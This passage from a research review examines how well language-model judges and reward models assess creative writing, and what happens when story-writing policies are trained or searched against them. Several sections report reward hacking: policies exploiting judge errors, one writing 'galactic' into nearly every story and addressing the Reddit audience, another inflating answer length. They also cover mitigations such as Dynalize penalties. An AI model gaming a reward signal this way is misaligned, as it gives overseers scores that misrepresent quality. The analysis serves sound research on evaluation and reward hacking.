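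An imprecise judge with no serious blind spot would produce about this result. Suppose each point of difference shifts a reader's preference by 0.27 standard deviations, and the typical differences in the three groups are 0.25, 2 and 3.5 points (a guess, since the averages aren't given). The expected rates are then 53, 71 and 83 percent. If the highest scores had gone to texts that exploited the reward model, agreement should have dropped for the largest differences, but it didn't.

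One of the printed examples is a passage about showing a first novel to one's father. The draft scores 3.30, the random revision 4.43 and the chosen revision 6.84, and the experts' ranking matched the scores. The chosen revision is also by far the shortest. The draft ends by comparing the memory of the father's belief to a compass, while the chosen revision ends "I swear I can still hear him now." GPT-4's judge had repeatedly recommended more anecdotes and sensory detail, whereas the writers' edits seem to have led the reward model to favor cuts.

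The result should be read cautiously. The writers whose edits trained the reward model and the writers who tested it had similar training, so they presumably had similar tastes. Each set contained a low-, a middle- and a high-scoring text, which partly samples the fitness range. But only one text per set was an elite, so the experts never had to choose between two revisions that both scored near the top, where most of a long search takes place. They also never saw the discarded revisions, so nobody knows whether the reward model rejected them correctly. Choosing the best of 20 is also mild optimization pressure, and a flaw that occurs in one revision in 500 would rarely have turned up.

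*StoryAlign* (2026) has reward models choose the best of 16 stories, but it evaluates the winners with another automatic judge. The paper mentions that it is hard to pick the very best from similar, good stories written by language models, which is consistent with the 55 percent that Chakrabarty and colleagues found for close scores.

### People revising with a judge's help

In *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), 48 university students used feedback from GPT-4.1 to revise argumentative essays of about 200 words, originally written by learners of English. One group saw a total score and a general comment, another saw marks on a rubric, and a third could also ask why a criterion had received its mark and request edits that would raise it. Students could accept or reject each edit. On the judge's rubric, the three groups' essays gained 16, 24 and 31 points out of 100, respectively.

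The judge that gave the feedback also measured these gains, so Bai and colleagues had two English tutors from a university language center rate 96 of the experiment's 192 essays. The tutors had five and eight years of experience with rubrics and didn't know which feedback the students had received. Both tutors rated 24 of the essays, and the other 72 got one rating each. An earlier check had compared the judge's scores with existing expert scores for 640 learner essays, none of them revised with the judge's help. The table gives the judge's agreement with experts as quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, and the tutors' agreement with each other as Krippendorff's alpha.

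| Score | Judge and experts, 640 learner essays | Judge and tutors, 96 revised essays | The two tutors, 24 essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Organization | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Vocabulary | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Language use | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Total | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Agreement was at least as high on the revised essays as on the others, and much higher for the total score. Different people rated the two sets, so the comparison is rough. The revised set may also have had an unusually wide spread of quality. Each student revised four essays, two of them without help from GPT-4.1, so a random half of the 192 probably includes many essays that improved slightly and many that gained 20 or 30 points. A wide spread raises a weighted kappa for the same reason that range restriction lowers a correlation. The 0.88 is good evidence that the judge can tell a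 slightly improved essay from a greatly improved one, but the tutors' ratings haven't been broken down to show whether it can rank the best essays.

In both sets, the judge agreed with experts most on language use and least on content. Similarly, the annotators and GPT-3.5 disagreed on everything except grammar and punctuation. The pattern did not hold in the Persian study, where people agreed least on fluency, with an intraclass correlation of 0.48. Habibzadeh and colleagues point out that current models seldom make outright grammatical errors, which leaves readers to disagree about style.

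The students could also reject advice they disliked, while GPT-3.5 never rejected any. One student complained that the suggested text kept getting longer without adding content, and a fully automatic loop would have put that text into the next draft.

### Why the results differ

These studies contradict each other less when similar judges are compared. Chakrabarty's reward model and Pan's offline judge both scored each paragraph separately, and their scores agreed reasonably well with people's. In Pan's experiment, only the judge that had followed the essay through its revisions failed. A system could therefore get criticism from a judge that has the revision history and use a fresh copy without that history to choose which version to keep.

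Selection is one possible explanation for why readers thought GPT-3.5's last rewrites were worse, while professional writers liked the revisions that the reward model chose. Pan's loop kept every rewrite, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues kept one revision in 20, and their random revisions were barely better than the drafts. The starting texts may matter just as much. Pan's loop began with essays by people, and a model can easily remove what was personal in them. The other study began with drafts by language models, which had clichés to remove. The Persian loop also began with machine drafts, and readers liked its revisions even though they weren't selected from a large pool, which suggests that selection isn't always necessary.

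The reward model had also learned from writers' edits, while Pan's judge had only a rubric and two sample essays. Five successive rewrites can move a text further from the original than one round of edits. The human ratings differed too. Ranking three versions side by side can reveal small improvements that are lost when strangers score single essays out of 10, although this would explain flat ratings better than falling ones.

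All of these differences occur together, so the published results can't show how much each one contributes. Even the comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which kept the procedure the same, changed both the model writing the essays and the model judging them, so GPT-4 may have narrowed the gap by writing better, judging better, or both. Separating the causes would take an experiment that starts from both human and machine drafts, revises each with and without selection, and has readers compare every result with the original without knowing which is which. None of these studies applied nearly as much optimization pressure as training a model's weights on a judge.

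## Story judges tested against readers' votes

The essay and story studies above each collected fewer than 3,000 human ratings, because the researchers had to recruit readers. Websites where people publish stories and vote on each other's work already have far more. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses such votes to provide a test for story judges and a training set for new ones. It first appeared in 2025, and several later projects have trained or tested judges on it.

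### From votes to pairs of stories

The stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a forum on the website Reddit where one user posts an idea and others reply with stories. Readers can upvote any story they like. Raw vote counts also reflect how long a story has been up and how many people happened to see it, so Fein and colleagues filtered the stories in four steps:

1. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words).
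2. They paired stories that answered the same prompt, and kept a pair only if the loser had at least 25 percent fewer votes than the winner.
3. They kept a pair only if the winner was the later of the two.
4. The winner was the longer story in 65 percent of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until winners were shorter as often as they were longer, and by similar amounts.

Suppose one story has 40 votes and another, posted two hours later, has 60. LitBench keeps this pair because the second story got more votes in less time. If the story with 60 votes had been posted first, its lead might only reflect the extra two hours, so LitBench would leave the pair out.

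This produced 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards. The filtering mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs with no control for posting time levelled off at 65 percent accuracy on the test. With 1.03 million pairs that controlled for time but not for length, it reached 70 percent, but it usually scored the longer story much higher. A search guided by that model would mostly have made stories longer.

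The same rules make the test easier than one built from random pairs of stories. They exclude near-ties, and a story that wins despite a late start probably has a real advantage. A LitBench score therefore measures a judge's accuracy on pairs with a fairly clear winner.

### What a vote leaves out

An upvote means that somebody liked a story enough to click, but they may not have read the other story in the pair, or even seen it. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that humor, social dynamics and an author's reputation can attract votes, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) wrongly describes LitBench's preferences as expert-annotated.

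Vote totals also don't show how much readers disagree. A story that beats another by 60 votes to 40 may have pleased nearly everyone slightly more, or it may have pleased a different and larger group. Researchers can't calculate inter-rater agreement without individual ratings, so they can't tell whether a judge that matches the votes 78 percent of the time is close to the highest match rate possible.

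The votes do reflect differences between the stories, though. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, the winners often had a twist or a good joke, while many losers felt dry or confusing. They also fitted a simple model that used only 32 automatically extracted features of the two stories. It predicted the winner 61 percent of the time, which is about half of the best off-the-shelf judge's advantage over guessing. In this model, passages of introspection counted in a story's favor, and sustained first-person narration counted against it.

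### How well judges predict the votes

Fein and colleagues tested ten off-the-shelf models, showing them the pairs in both orders and asking for an explanation before each verdict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched readers' votes most often, at 73 percent. DeepSeek-R1 reached 71 percent, GPT-4.1 70, and the small Llama 3.1 8B 58. Reward models trained on LitBench's own pairs reached 78 percent, although the largest had only about 8 billion parameters.

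All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. More recent scores are mostly for small open models, so they are little help in judging the strongest current systems. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 57 to 70 percent for six public reward models. Wei and colleagues got 69 percent from an 8-billion-parameter model before training it on LitBench and 81 percent after. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a model four times that size and got 79 percent on a different set of held-out LitBench pairs. Three teams using different methods finished within three points of each other. Noise in the votes may make it hard to score much higher, but nobody has measured that noise.

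In the original study, accuracy fell to 72 percent when the trained judge had to write out its reasoning first. Fein and colleagues suggest that reasoning adds noise to judgments of story quality. But their judge had learned to reason from explanations by GPT-4.1, which was right only 70 percent of the time, so the explanations may have been the problem. Later results suggest that reasoning can help. The judge that reached 81 percent works from a list of criteria that a model writes for each prompt. Raychev and colleagues rewarded judges for any reasoning that led to the right verdict. At every size, these judges were more accurate on LitBench stories than judges that gave only a verdict, although "right" meant agreeing with a larger model.

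### The best and worst of 64 new stories

People wrote the stories in LitBench, but a search usually has to choose among stories written by a language model, so Fein and colleagues ran a separate study. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the best reward model ranked them. Then 46 paid participants from the United States and Britain compared the highest- and lowest-ranked stories for each prompt, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair.

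Readers chose the story that the reward model ranked highest 56.4 percent of the time. In the first version of the paper, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) reported the split as 57 to 41 percent and said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed at chance on the new stories. They believe the result confirms that the reward model generalizes to stories written by language models.

This is weak confirmation. The 56.4 percent rate isn't directly comparable with the 78 percent on the benchmark, because a vote total averages over many readers and each participant here is a single reader. But the top and bottom of 64 stories should be very easy to tell apart. With the sound judge from the earlier normal example, and readers whose ratings correlate at 0.40, a single reader would prefer the top story 91 percent of the time. On the same assumptions, a rate of 56.4 percent corresponds to a correlation of only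 about 0.05 between the reward model's score and a reader's rating.

The estimate is rough. One pair per prompt would give about 460 votes. If votes on the same pair correlate at 0.3, they carry as much information as about 111 independent votes. The 95 percent interval would then run from roughly 47 to 66 percent, and even 66 percent would correspond to a correlation of 0.12.

Several things could explain such a low figure. Stories by one or two models for the same prompt probably differ less than stories by 64 different people. Paid participants may not share the tastes of Reddit users. The reward model was trained only on stories by people, so features of machine prose that were missing from its training data may have distorted its scores.

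The study can't separate these explanations, because participants never compared a top-ranked story with a typical one, or two top-ranked stories with each other. If a few of the lowest-ranked stories were unusually bad, readers' dislike of those stories could explain the whole preference. With a correlation of 0.05, a reader would prefer the top story to a randomly chosen one only about 53 percent of the time.

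Judges trained on one group's preferences also do poorly on another's. Fein and colleagues tested their reward model on five sets of comparisons that Chakrabarty and colleagues had used, many of them with expert labels. It scored 67 percent on one set and between 47 and 54 percent on the other four. In the other direction, the reward model that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on writers' edits scored 24 percent on *StoryAlign*'s test of picking the preferred story out of four, where guessing would give 25 percent.

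### Pairs without the easy cues

A judge can score well on many standard tests by spotting mistakes. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench to test judges after filtering out texts with such mistakes. The benchmark has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, ranging from fiction and poetry to advertisements and speeches. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every assignment, and an automatic filter removed the roughly 15 percent with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the assignment.

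Eleven trained annotators then scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative and publishable, 2 competent but predictable, and 1 formulaic. A pair entered the test if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least a point, and the texts were roughly similar in length.

Four standard reward models averaged 52.7 percent, and fourteen language models acting as judges averaged 53.9 percent. Two of the judges also have LitBench scores, so the two tests can be compared on the same models.

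| Judge | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench, English | English fiction only | WritingPreferenceBench, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 49% | 41% | 52% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 70% | 57% | 56% | 44% |

The judges were missing a difference that the trained annotators thought was large. In English, the preferred texts had an average score of 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6.

Individual judges differed more than the averages show. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 66 percent in English and 63 percent in Chinese, far above what guessing would produce with this many pairs. OpenAI's o3 got 42 percent in Chinese, which is too low to be guessing and suggests that it tended to prefer what the annotators disliked. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model that reasons before answering, reached 82 percent in English, but two similar models scored 57 and 63 percent, and the reason for the gap is unclear. Ying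 and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from reasoning among the language-model judges. These results weaken their conclusion that judging creative work requires explicit reasoning.

Newer judges haven't done much better. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave 263 of the pairs to eight judges, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6 but none of the strongest models of late 2026. Accuracy ranged from 51 to 64 percent, and a rubric made almost no difference. Many verdicts depended on the order of the texts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model that guided StorySpark's search, gave contradictory verdicts on 62 percent of the pairs when the order was reversed. Since a contradiction counts as half right, its overall accuracy of 58 percent implies it was right about 72 percent of the time when it gave the same answer twice. For a search,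 asking in both orders and ignoring contradictory verdicts would therefore be worth the extra model calls.

### Were the missing mistakes the reason?

Ying and colleagues attribute the low scores to the removal of objective cues. They contrast these scores with the 95 percent that reward models reach on a standard test of safety, factual accuracy and following instructions. But that test contains quite different texts, so isolating the effect of the cues would require giving the same judges the same pairs with and without the mistakes.

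The comparison with LitBench has a similar problem. Fein and colleagues found that grammatical errors and incoherence were not typical of LitBench's losing stories either, so mistakes alone can't explain why judges do better there. LitBench also uses stories written by people and judged by readers' votes, while WritingPreferenceBench uses machine-written texts and trained annotators. Length doesn't explain the gap. LitBench balances it, but the preferred English texts in WritingPreferenceBench average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, even though the pairs are described as matched for length. A judge that simply favors longer texts should therefore have had an advantage on WritingPreferenceBench.

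*StoryAlign* offers more direct evidence because it sorts its sets of four stories by the quality that most distinguishes the preferred one. GPT-4o, the best existing judge it tested, picked the preferred story 73 percent of the time when that quality was fluency, but only 63 or 64 percent when it was coherence or creativity. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 were also most accurate on fluency. Language models voted on most of the labels before people checked them. This may have raised all the scores, but it wouldn't obviously raise the fluency scores more than the others.

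### Poems, scripts and very small samples

*Beyond Correctness* also emphasizes how much accuracy varies by genre, with individual models ranging from 18 to 82 percent. Both figures are for Chinese poetry, and the printed percentages imply only 11 pairs of Chinese poems. One reward model got 2 pairs right and another got 9. Random guessing would get 2 or fewer right, or 9 or more, about 7 percent of the time, so one or two such results among 21 models would be unsurprising.

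English scriptwriting has only about 23 pairs, but 13 of the 14 language-model judges agreed with the annotators on less than half of them, and average agreement was 32 percent. If the judges were guessing, about half of them should have been above 50 percent. They seem to share a preference that the annotators didn't have. If so, adding more judges of the same kind to a search would not correct it. On English poetry, none of the 14 was below 50 percent. Agreement on one kind of writing is therefore poor evidence of agreement on another, and anyone evolving scripts should check the judge on scripts.

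### A search among fluent candidates

Nearly all the candidates in a search with a current language model are fluent from the start, and the search soon discards the few that are incoherent or ignore the prompt. The remaining candidates resemble the pairs in WritingPreferenceBench, but they are probably harder to judge because they often come from one model and no annotator has made sure that they differ in quality.

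A judge's average accuracy over easy and hard pairs can badly misrepresent its accuracy in such a search. Suppose 40 percent of the pairs in a benchmark contain an obvious flaw, and a judge gets 95 percent of these right but only 55 percent of the others. Its overall accuracy is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 55 = 71 percent, about the same as a good off-the-shelf judge on LitBench. In a search where no candidate has an obvious flaw, its accuracy would be only 55 percent.

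If scores and ratings are jointly normal, a judge that ranks a share *p* of random pairs correctly has a correlation with the ratings of

*r* = sin(π(*p* − 0.5))

The correlation is 0.61 at 71 percent accuracy and 0.16 at 55 percent. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates would then be 1.54 standard deviations better than average at 71 percent accuracy and 0.39 at 55 percent. The search still helps, but only about a quarter as much as the benchmark figure suggests, and only if the judge's remaining errors are random. With such a weak signal, even a mild shared preference for something readers don't care about could decide which stories the search keeps.

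## Story writers trained on judges learned from readers' votes

A search leaves the writing model as it is and chooses among its stories. Training changes the model itself, so that the kinds of story a judge prefers become more likely every time the model writes. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. Raychev and colleagues use a method called online direct preference optimization, in which each step goes as follows:

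1. The policy writes two stories for each of 192 prompts.
2. A judge compares the two stories in both orders. If its verdicts cancel out, the program drops the pair.
3. The program adjusts the policy's weights to make the winning story more probable and the losing story less probable.
4. The changed policy writes new stories for the next step.

The third step reduces the loss

loss = −log σ(β*m*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

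Here *m* is how much more the policy has raised the winner's log-probability than the loser's, relative to a frozen copy from before training. The constant β sets how quickly the push to widen this gap fades as *m* grows. When *m* is 20, the push has 80 percent of its initial strength if β is 0.02, but only 24 percent if β is 0.1. A smaller β therefore means more optimization pressure, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

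Another common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the policy write several stories for the same prompt and scores each one. It then makes stories that score above the group's average more probable and the rest less probable.

With either method, a judge's slight preference can compound. As a made-up example, suppose one story in 1,000 ends with the hero waking from a dream, and the judge likes such endings just enough to raise their odds by 5 percent at every step. After 200 steps, the odds are about 17,000 times higher, and 95 percent of the stories end with a dream. By comparison, choosing the best of 20 stories could make those endings at most 20 times as common.

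### More accurate judges that trained worse writers

Reddit users can't vote on every story a policy writes during training, so Raychev and colleagues used their 32-billion-parameter judge instead, which had matched the votes on 79 percent of LitBench pairs. This reference judge labeled about 21,800 other pairs of Reddit stories, and smaller judges learned from its labels. Some, called direct judges, learned to give only a verdict, while the reasoning judges learned to write out their reasoning first. Raychev and colleagues then trained a policy with each smaller judge and used the reference judge to compare the policies' stories.

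The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of Reddit stories, but policies trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak rating in seven of the eight settings that held policy and judge sizes fixed. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of *d* points means a 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) chance of winning a comparison. The last column of the table applies this formula.

| Policy (billions of parameters) | Judge (billions of parameters) | Lead of the direct judge's policy at its peak | 95% interval | Implied share of wins |
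|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7 | 4 | 113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4 | 1.7 | 145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4 | 4 | 135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4 | 8 | 41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4 | 14 | 269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8 | 4 | 302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

The intervals account only for chance in which comparisons the reference judge made. Each policy was trained only once, and a second run might have produced different results.

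The four-billion-parameter policies, each trained with a judge of the same size, have a separate set of ratings. The reference judge's ratings peaked at 961 for the policy trained on the direct judge and at 803 for the one trained on the reasoning judge. The second policy had fallen to 501 by step 460, when it had written about 88,000 pairs of stories. At that gap, the reference judge would choose a story from the peak over one from step 460 about 85 percent of the time. Over the same period, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972. Only the directions of change can be compared between the two judges, because their scales differ.

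Some of that fall is probably luck, because the peak is the highest of nearly 50 ratings and so is likely to be an overestimate. The ratings are also unstable: another policy in the same comparison went from 414 to 542 in ten steps. But luck at the peak should affect both kinds of judge, and across the eight settings, policies trained on reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between peak and finish, compared with 60 for those trained on direct judges.

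The same mismatch appeared within the training of one reasoning judge. Its accuracy rose from 79.2 percent after 250 steps to 82.3 percent after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

### Why accuracy can mislead

A judge's accuracy depends only on how many mistakes it makes, but the effect of those mistakes on a policy also depends on whether they all push the same way. Suppose one judge gets 20 of 100 pairs wrong, wrongly picking the dream ending in 10 and wrongly rejecting it in the other 10. Another judge gets only 10 pairs wrong, but wrongly picks the dream ending in all of them. Only the second judge would push the policy toward dream endings, even though it is more accurate.

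The two measurements also use different stories. The accuracy figures come from Reddit stories by people, whereas a judge used in training scores only the policy's own stories, which change at every step. Raychev and colleagues suggest that the reasoning judges may have learned lines of argument that work on Reddit stories and fail on the policy's later ones, but they haven't tested this. Reasoning may not be the cause, because the training methods also differed. The direct judges learned by imitating labels and the reasoning judges by trial and reward. Earlier studies had found that a judge's accuracy can be a poor guide to its value in training, as Raychev and colleagues acknowledge. Their paper shows this for story judges that answer in words, at several model sizes.

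One response, in *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), is to train a story judge on the choices of professional screenwriters and give its confident mistakes three times the weight of its confident correct answers. This might remove the consistent biases that do the most damage in training. The judge agrees with people 68 percent of the time, but this is again an accuracy on fixed pairs, so it can't show whether the weighting removed those biases.

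Judging ability still mattered. For a four-billion-parameter policy, enlarging the direct judge from four to 14 billion parameters raised the policy's peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719 on the scale shared by all the settings. More optimization pressure sometimes helped too. When Raychev and colleagues reduced β from 0.1 to 0.002 with a direct judge, the peak rating rose from about 380 to over 1,100. But the largest policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at around step 130, long before the smaller ones, which would make sense if more capable policies exploit a judge's errors sooner.

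### Nobody read the new stories

All of these ratings come from the reference judge, and no person rated the stories that the policies wrote. The judge's 79 percent agreement with votes was measured on Reddit stories written by people. A fall in its ratings could mean that the policies' stories got worse, or that they had become unlike anything it was trained to judge. The reference judge may also be biased towards the winners. It is a direct judge from the same model family as the smaller judges, and they were trained on its labels. A policy that exploits a weakness in a small direct judge may therefore be exploiting the same weakness in the reference judge.

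Raychev and colleagues checked this with a second judge, a larger model from the same family that had no part in the training. It compared 80 pairs of stories, each with one story from a direct judge's policy and one from a reasoning judge's policy, both at their peaks, and chose the direct judge's policy 42 times. They call this inconclusive, and it does leave open which policy is better. But the leads in the table imply that the reference judge would have chosen the direct judge's policy about 60 times, or 75 percent, which is well above the second judge's 95 percent interval of 42 to 63 percent. So either the second judge was choosing almost at random on these stories, or the reference judge exaggerates the difference.

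Pairwise ratings can also miss a problem that any reader of several stories would notice. One policy trained on the direct judge, at its peak, began 94 percent of its stories with the same line. Neither a judge nor a person who sees only one story from each policy can tell that the opening is a formula. A human study of trained policies would therefore have to give each reader several stories from the same policy.

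### "Galactic" stories and evolving penalties

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a policy directly on a LitBench reward model. The policy had 35 billion parameters and wrote 512 stories at each of 200 steps, for a total of 102,400. Fein and colleagues had already found reason to doubt such a model's judgment of machine-written stories. The readers they recruited only slightly preferred the new stories that a LitBench reward model ranked highest to those it ranked lowest.

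The reward model's score kept rising, but the policy's score on an outside benchmark, EQ-Bench Creative Writing, peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and ended at 54.8. By then almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The policy came to write for a particular audience even in the notes it produces before each story, which the reward model doesn't score. The share of notes that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 percent.

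Baldo and colleagues' remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties during training. Every five training steps, the large language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent stories and their reward scores. It looks for a flaw that the higher-scoring stories share and describes it so that a judge can recognize it in a single story. A smaller model then checks every new story for the flaws listed so far, and the program subtracts half a point for each flaw the model finds. A story with a reward score of 12 and three listed flaws would get 10.5. The program drops a flaw from the list when the model finds it in none of the stories in a step.

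GLM 5.2 proposed 15 penalties for the stories. The first, at step 10, was for circular dialogue that only sounds profound. Later ones covered plots that escalate to a cosmic scale, sentimental epilogues that go on too long, and skeptics who change their minds immediately. With the penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, although the reward model's score was lower than it was without them.

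This result is not fully independent of the training. In the benchmark, the policy writes 96 stories, and a language model marks each one from 0 to 20 on 22 criteria. Baldo and colleagues used GLM 5.2 for the marking, the same model that wrote the penalties. A policy that has learned to avoid what GLM 5.2 penalizes should get better marks from it, whether or not readers like the stories more. When Baldo and colleagues applied Dynalize to counseling conversations, marks from two other models supported GLM 5.2's result. They didn't repeat that check for the stories, and no people rated them.

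The decline without penalties is better evidence, because GLM 5.2 played no part in that training run. The decline is modest, though. The average over the last 50 steps was 56.0, about three points below the peak, and the peak is the best of several measurements. A program can measure the spread of "galactic" by counting the word, without relying on any model's opinion. A reader might enjoy one galactic story, but readers are unlikely to want one in answer to every prompt.

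Retraining the reward model did not solve the problem in the counseling task. Baldo and colleagues used about 15,000 additional pairs, each with a good reply and a reply that showed one of the flaws they had found. The model's accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.5 to 78.6 percent. When a policy was trained on the new version, its reward scores still kept rising while its benchmark results fell, and most of the flaws it developed were new. Test-set accuracy did not reveal the original flaws or the new ones.

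### Screenwriters rate a trained policy

The judge in Wang, Hou and colleagues' *EvolvR* (2025) learned from human ratings of short stories, not from votes. The ratings came from the collection on which Chhun and colleagues had tested their judges. The judge scored each new story alongside one that the untrained model had written for the same prompt, and GRPO used the scores to train a policy with seven billion parameters. Four professional screenwriters then used a 1-to-5 scale to rate stories from before and after training.

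| Criterion | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.40 | 4.59 |
| Coherence | 4.34 | 4.25 |
| Empathy | 2.64 | 2.76 |
| Surprise | 2.74 | 2.96 |
| Engagement | 3.10 | 3.25 |
| Complexity | 3.58 | 3.73 |
| Average | 3.46 | 3.59 |

The trained policy won 64 percent of its comparisons with the original model. It won 32 percent of its comparisons with the human stories in the collection, up from 22 percent before training.

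These gains are small and uncertain. The unrounded averages for each criterion are all multiples of 1/80, which suggests that the four screenwriters each rated the same 20 stories per model. If so, and if the two sets of stories are treated as independent, even the largest gain, 0.22 points for surprise, is only about 1.2 standard errors. Five of the six criteria improved, but these aren't five independent pieces of evidence, because readers who like a story tend to rate it higher on several criteria.

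Wang and colleagues also don't report whether the screenwriters knew which model had written each story. They told the screenwriters to use the collection's existing human ratings as a benchmark, and the judge had learned from those same ratings. This makes the screenwriters' scores more consistent, but less independent of the standard the policy was trained to meet. The correlation between any two screenwriters averaged 0.49 to 0.59 on individual stories and exceeded 0.91 on the models' average scores. The higher figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because there were only four models and one was clearly worse than the rest.

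The screenwriters saw the policy only at the end of its training, so one can't tell from their ratings whether an earlier version was better or whether more training would have made the stories worse. At most, one can conclude that this amount of training did no obvious harm and may have helped a little.

### A high reward score that people didn't reward

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, had people rate a policy that had pushed its reward score unusually high. Their reward model learned from 200,000 human choices between two pieces of writing. They trained one policy on this reward model alone. For another, they also lowered the reward of any answer that broke an explicit rule in the task, such as a word limit, by enough to put it below the group's average. If *n* answers have rewards that add up to *R*, *k* of them break a rule, and the best of those *k* has a reward of *b*,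 the deduction is

δ = (*n*(*b* + γ) − *R*) / (*n* − *k*)

where γ is how far below the new average that answer must end up. Suppose three answers have a total reward of 19, and the one that breaks a rule has 8. With γ = 1, the deduction is (3 × 9 − 19) / 2 = 4. The offending answer drops to 4, the average drops to 5, and training makes the answer less probable.

The policy trained on the reward model alone got the highest reward scores, and its answers grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average. But when people compared the two policies' answers to 200 tasks, they preferred the policy with deductions in 45.5 percent of cases, and the rest were ties or losses. They also rated the reward-only policy's content quality as satisfactory less often. Higher reward scores thus went with lower human ratings, as one would expect from reward hacking.

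This is weak evidence about stories, however. Liao and colleagues drew the 200 tasks at random from a set of 890 Chinese-language tasks, and only about 6 percent of that set are stories or other fiction. The others include contracts, business letters and teaching plans. In addition, many of the reward-only policy's faults were failures to follow instructions, which a reader can mark down without thinking the prose any worse. For instance, it wrote a very long message from a chief executive when the task asked for a concise one.

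Human raters also didn't compare the reward-only policy with the model it started from, so their ratings can't show that training made the writing worse. On a separate writing benchmark scored by Anthropic's Claude, the model's score rose from 6.14 to 7.05 after training. Liao and colleagues describe their raters as experts in one place and as trained annotators in another. They mention blinding only for an earlier task, in which people chose reference answers. In their abstract, they report an expert win rate of 72.75 percent, which matches neither the 45.5 percent nor the 33.5 percent that their policy achieved against a simpler way of combining the two rewards.

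### Blind readers and a judge that overrates its pupil

*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest human evidence that training on a judge can improve stories, though its judge did not learn from votes or ratings. The study had Gemini 3 Flash score stories against a detailed rubric and used the scores to train a nine-billion-parameter model. For each prompt, the model learned from five stories of its own and one published story by a person. In a blind comparison, readers clearly preferred the trained model to the original and often praised its stories' atmosphere and voice.

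Readers rated the trained policy about level with a model three times its size. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge used to train the policy, also compared the finished models. Its ratings put the policy 134 Elo points ahead of the larger model, which corresponds to winning 68 percent of comparisons. Bias towards the policy it had trained could explain the difference from the readers' ratings, but so could ordinary imprecision in the human comparison.

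Rajendhran and colleagues also had to correct the judge by hand. Policies trained on the rubric's positive criteria wrote purple prose, so the researchers added a deduction for overwrought language. Very short stories scored too high because they had fewer sentences to fault, so the researchers reduced the reward for those. These corrections serve the same purpose as the penalties in Dynalize, but here people noticed the problems by reading the stories.

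Readers have not yet rated successive versions of a story policy as its training score rises. Testing the steep fall in the study by Raychev and colleagues would take few readers. If readers preferred the stories from the peak to those from step 460 as strongly as the reference judge does, 85 percent to 15, about 14 independent pairs would usually be enough to detect the preference. A weaker preference would take more pairs.

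## Expert and ordinary readers as the standard for stories and poems

The reward model trained on professional writers' edits learned to predict trained writers' preferences, but it did hardly better than chance on pairs that ordinary chatbot users had judged. Whether a judge passes a check can therefore depend on whose ratings it is compared with. Researchers have compared judges' ratings with those of professional writers, magazine editors, graduate students and members of the public, and sometimes with their own. Some of these groups disagree so strongly that a judge can hardly match one without failing against another.

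*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of language-model judges with experts. It adapted the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking into 14 yes-or-no tests of a finished story, grouped under fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Ten creative writers applied the tests to 48 stories, some by professional authors and some by language models. The professionals' stories passed between three and ten times as many tests as the models' stories. When language models applied the same tests, none of their assessments correlated positively with the writers' assessments.

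Those models are long out of date, but newer studies also mix machine-written stories with professional ones. If a judge scores the machine-written stories too high, this mixing lowers its overall correlation with experts, even if it ranks the machine-written stories well among themselves.

### Opposite verdicts on the same stories

The size of this effect can be worked out from *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025). For this study, 60 people and 60 language models wrote stories of about five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Removing unusually short and long stories left 431. The experts, two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, rated every story. Another 96 people from the British public rated 273 of the stories, with five ratings for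 each. Three language models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4) rated all the stories. Each rater also guessed whether a person or a machine had written the story. The table gives average creativity ratings out of 5.

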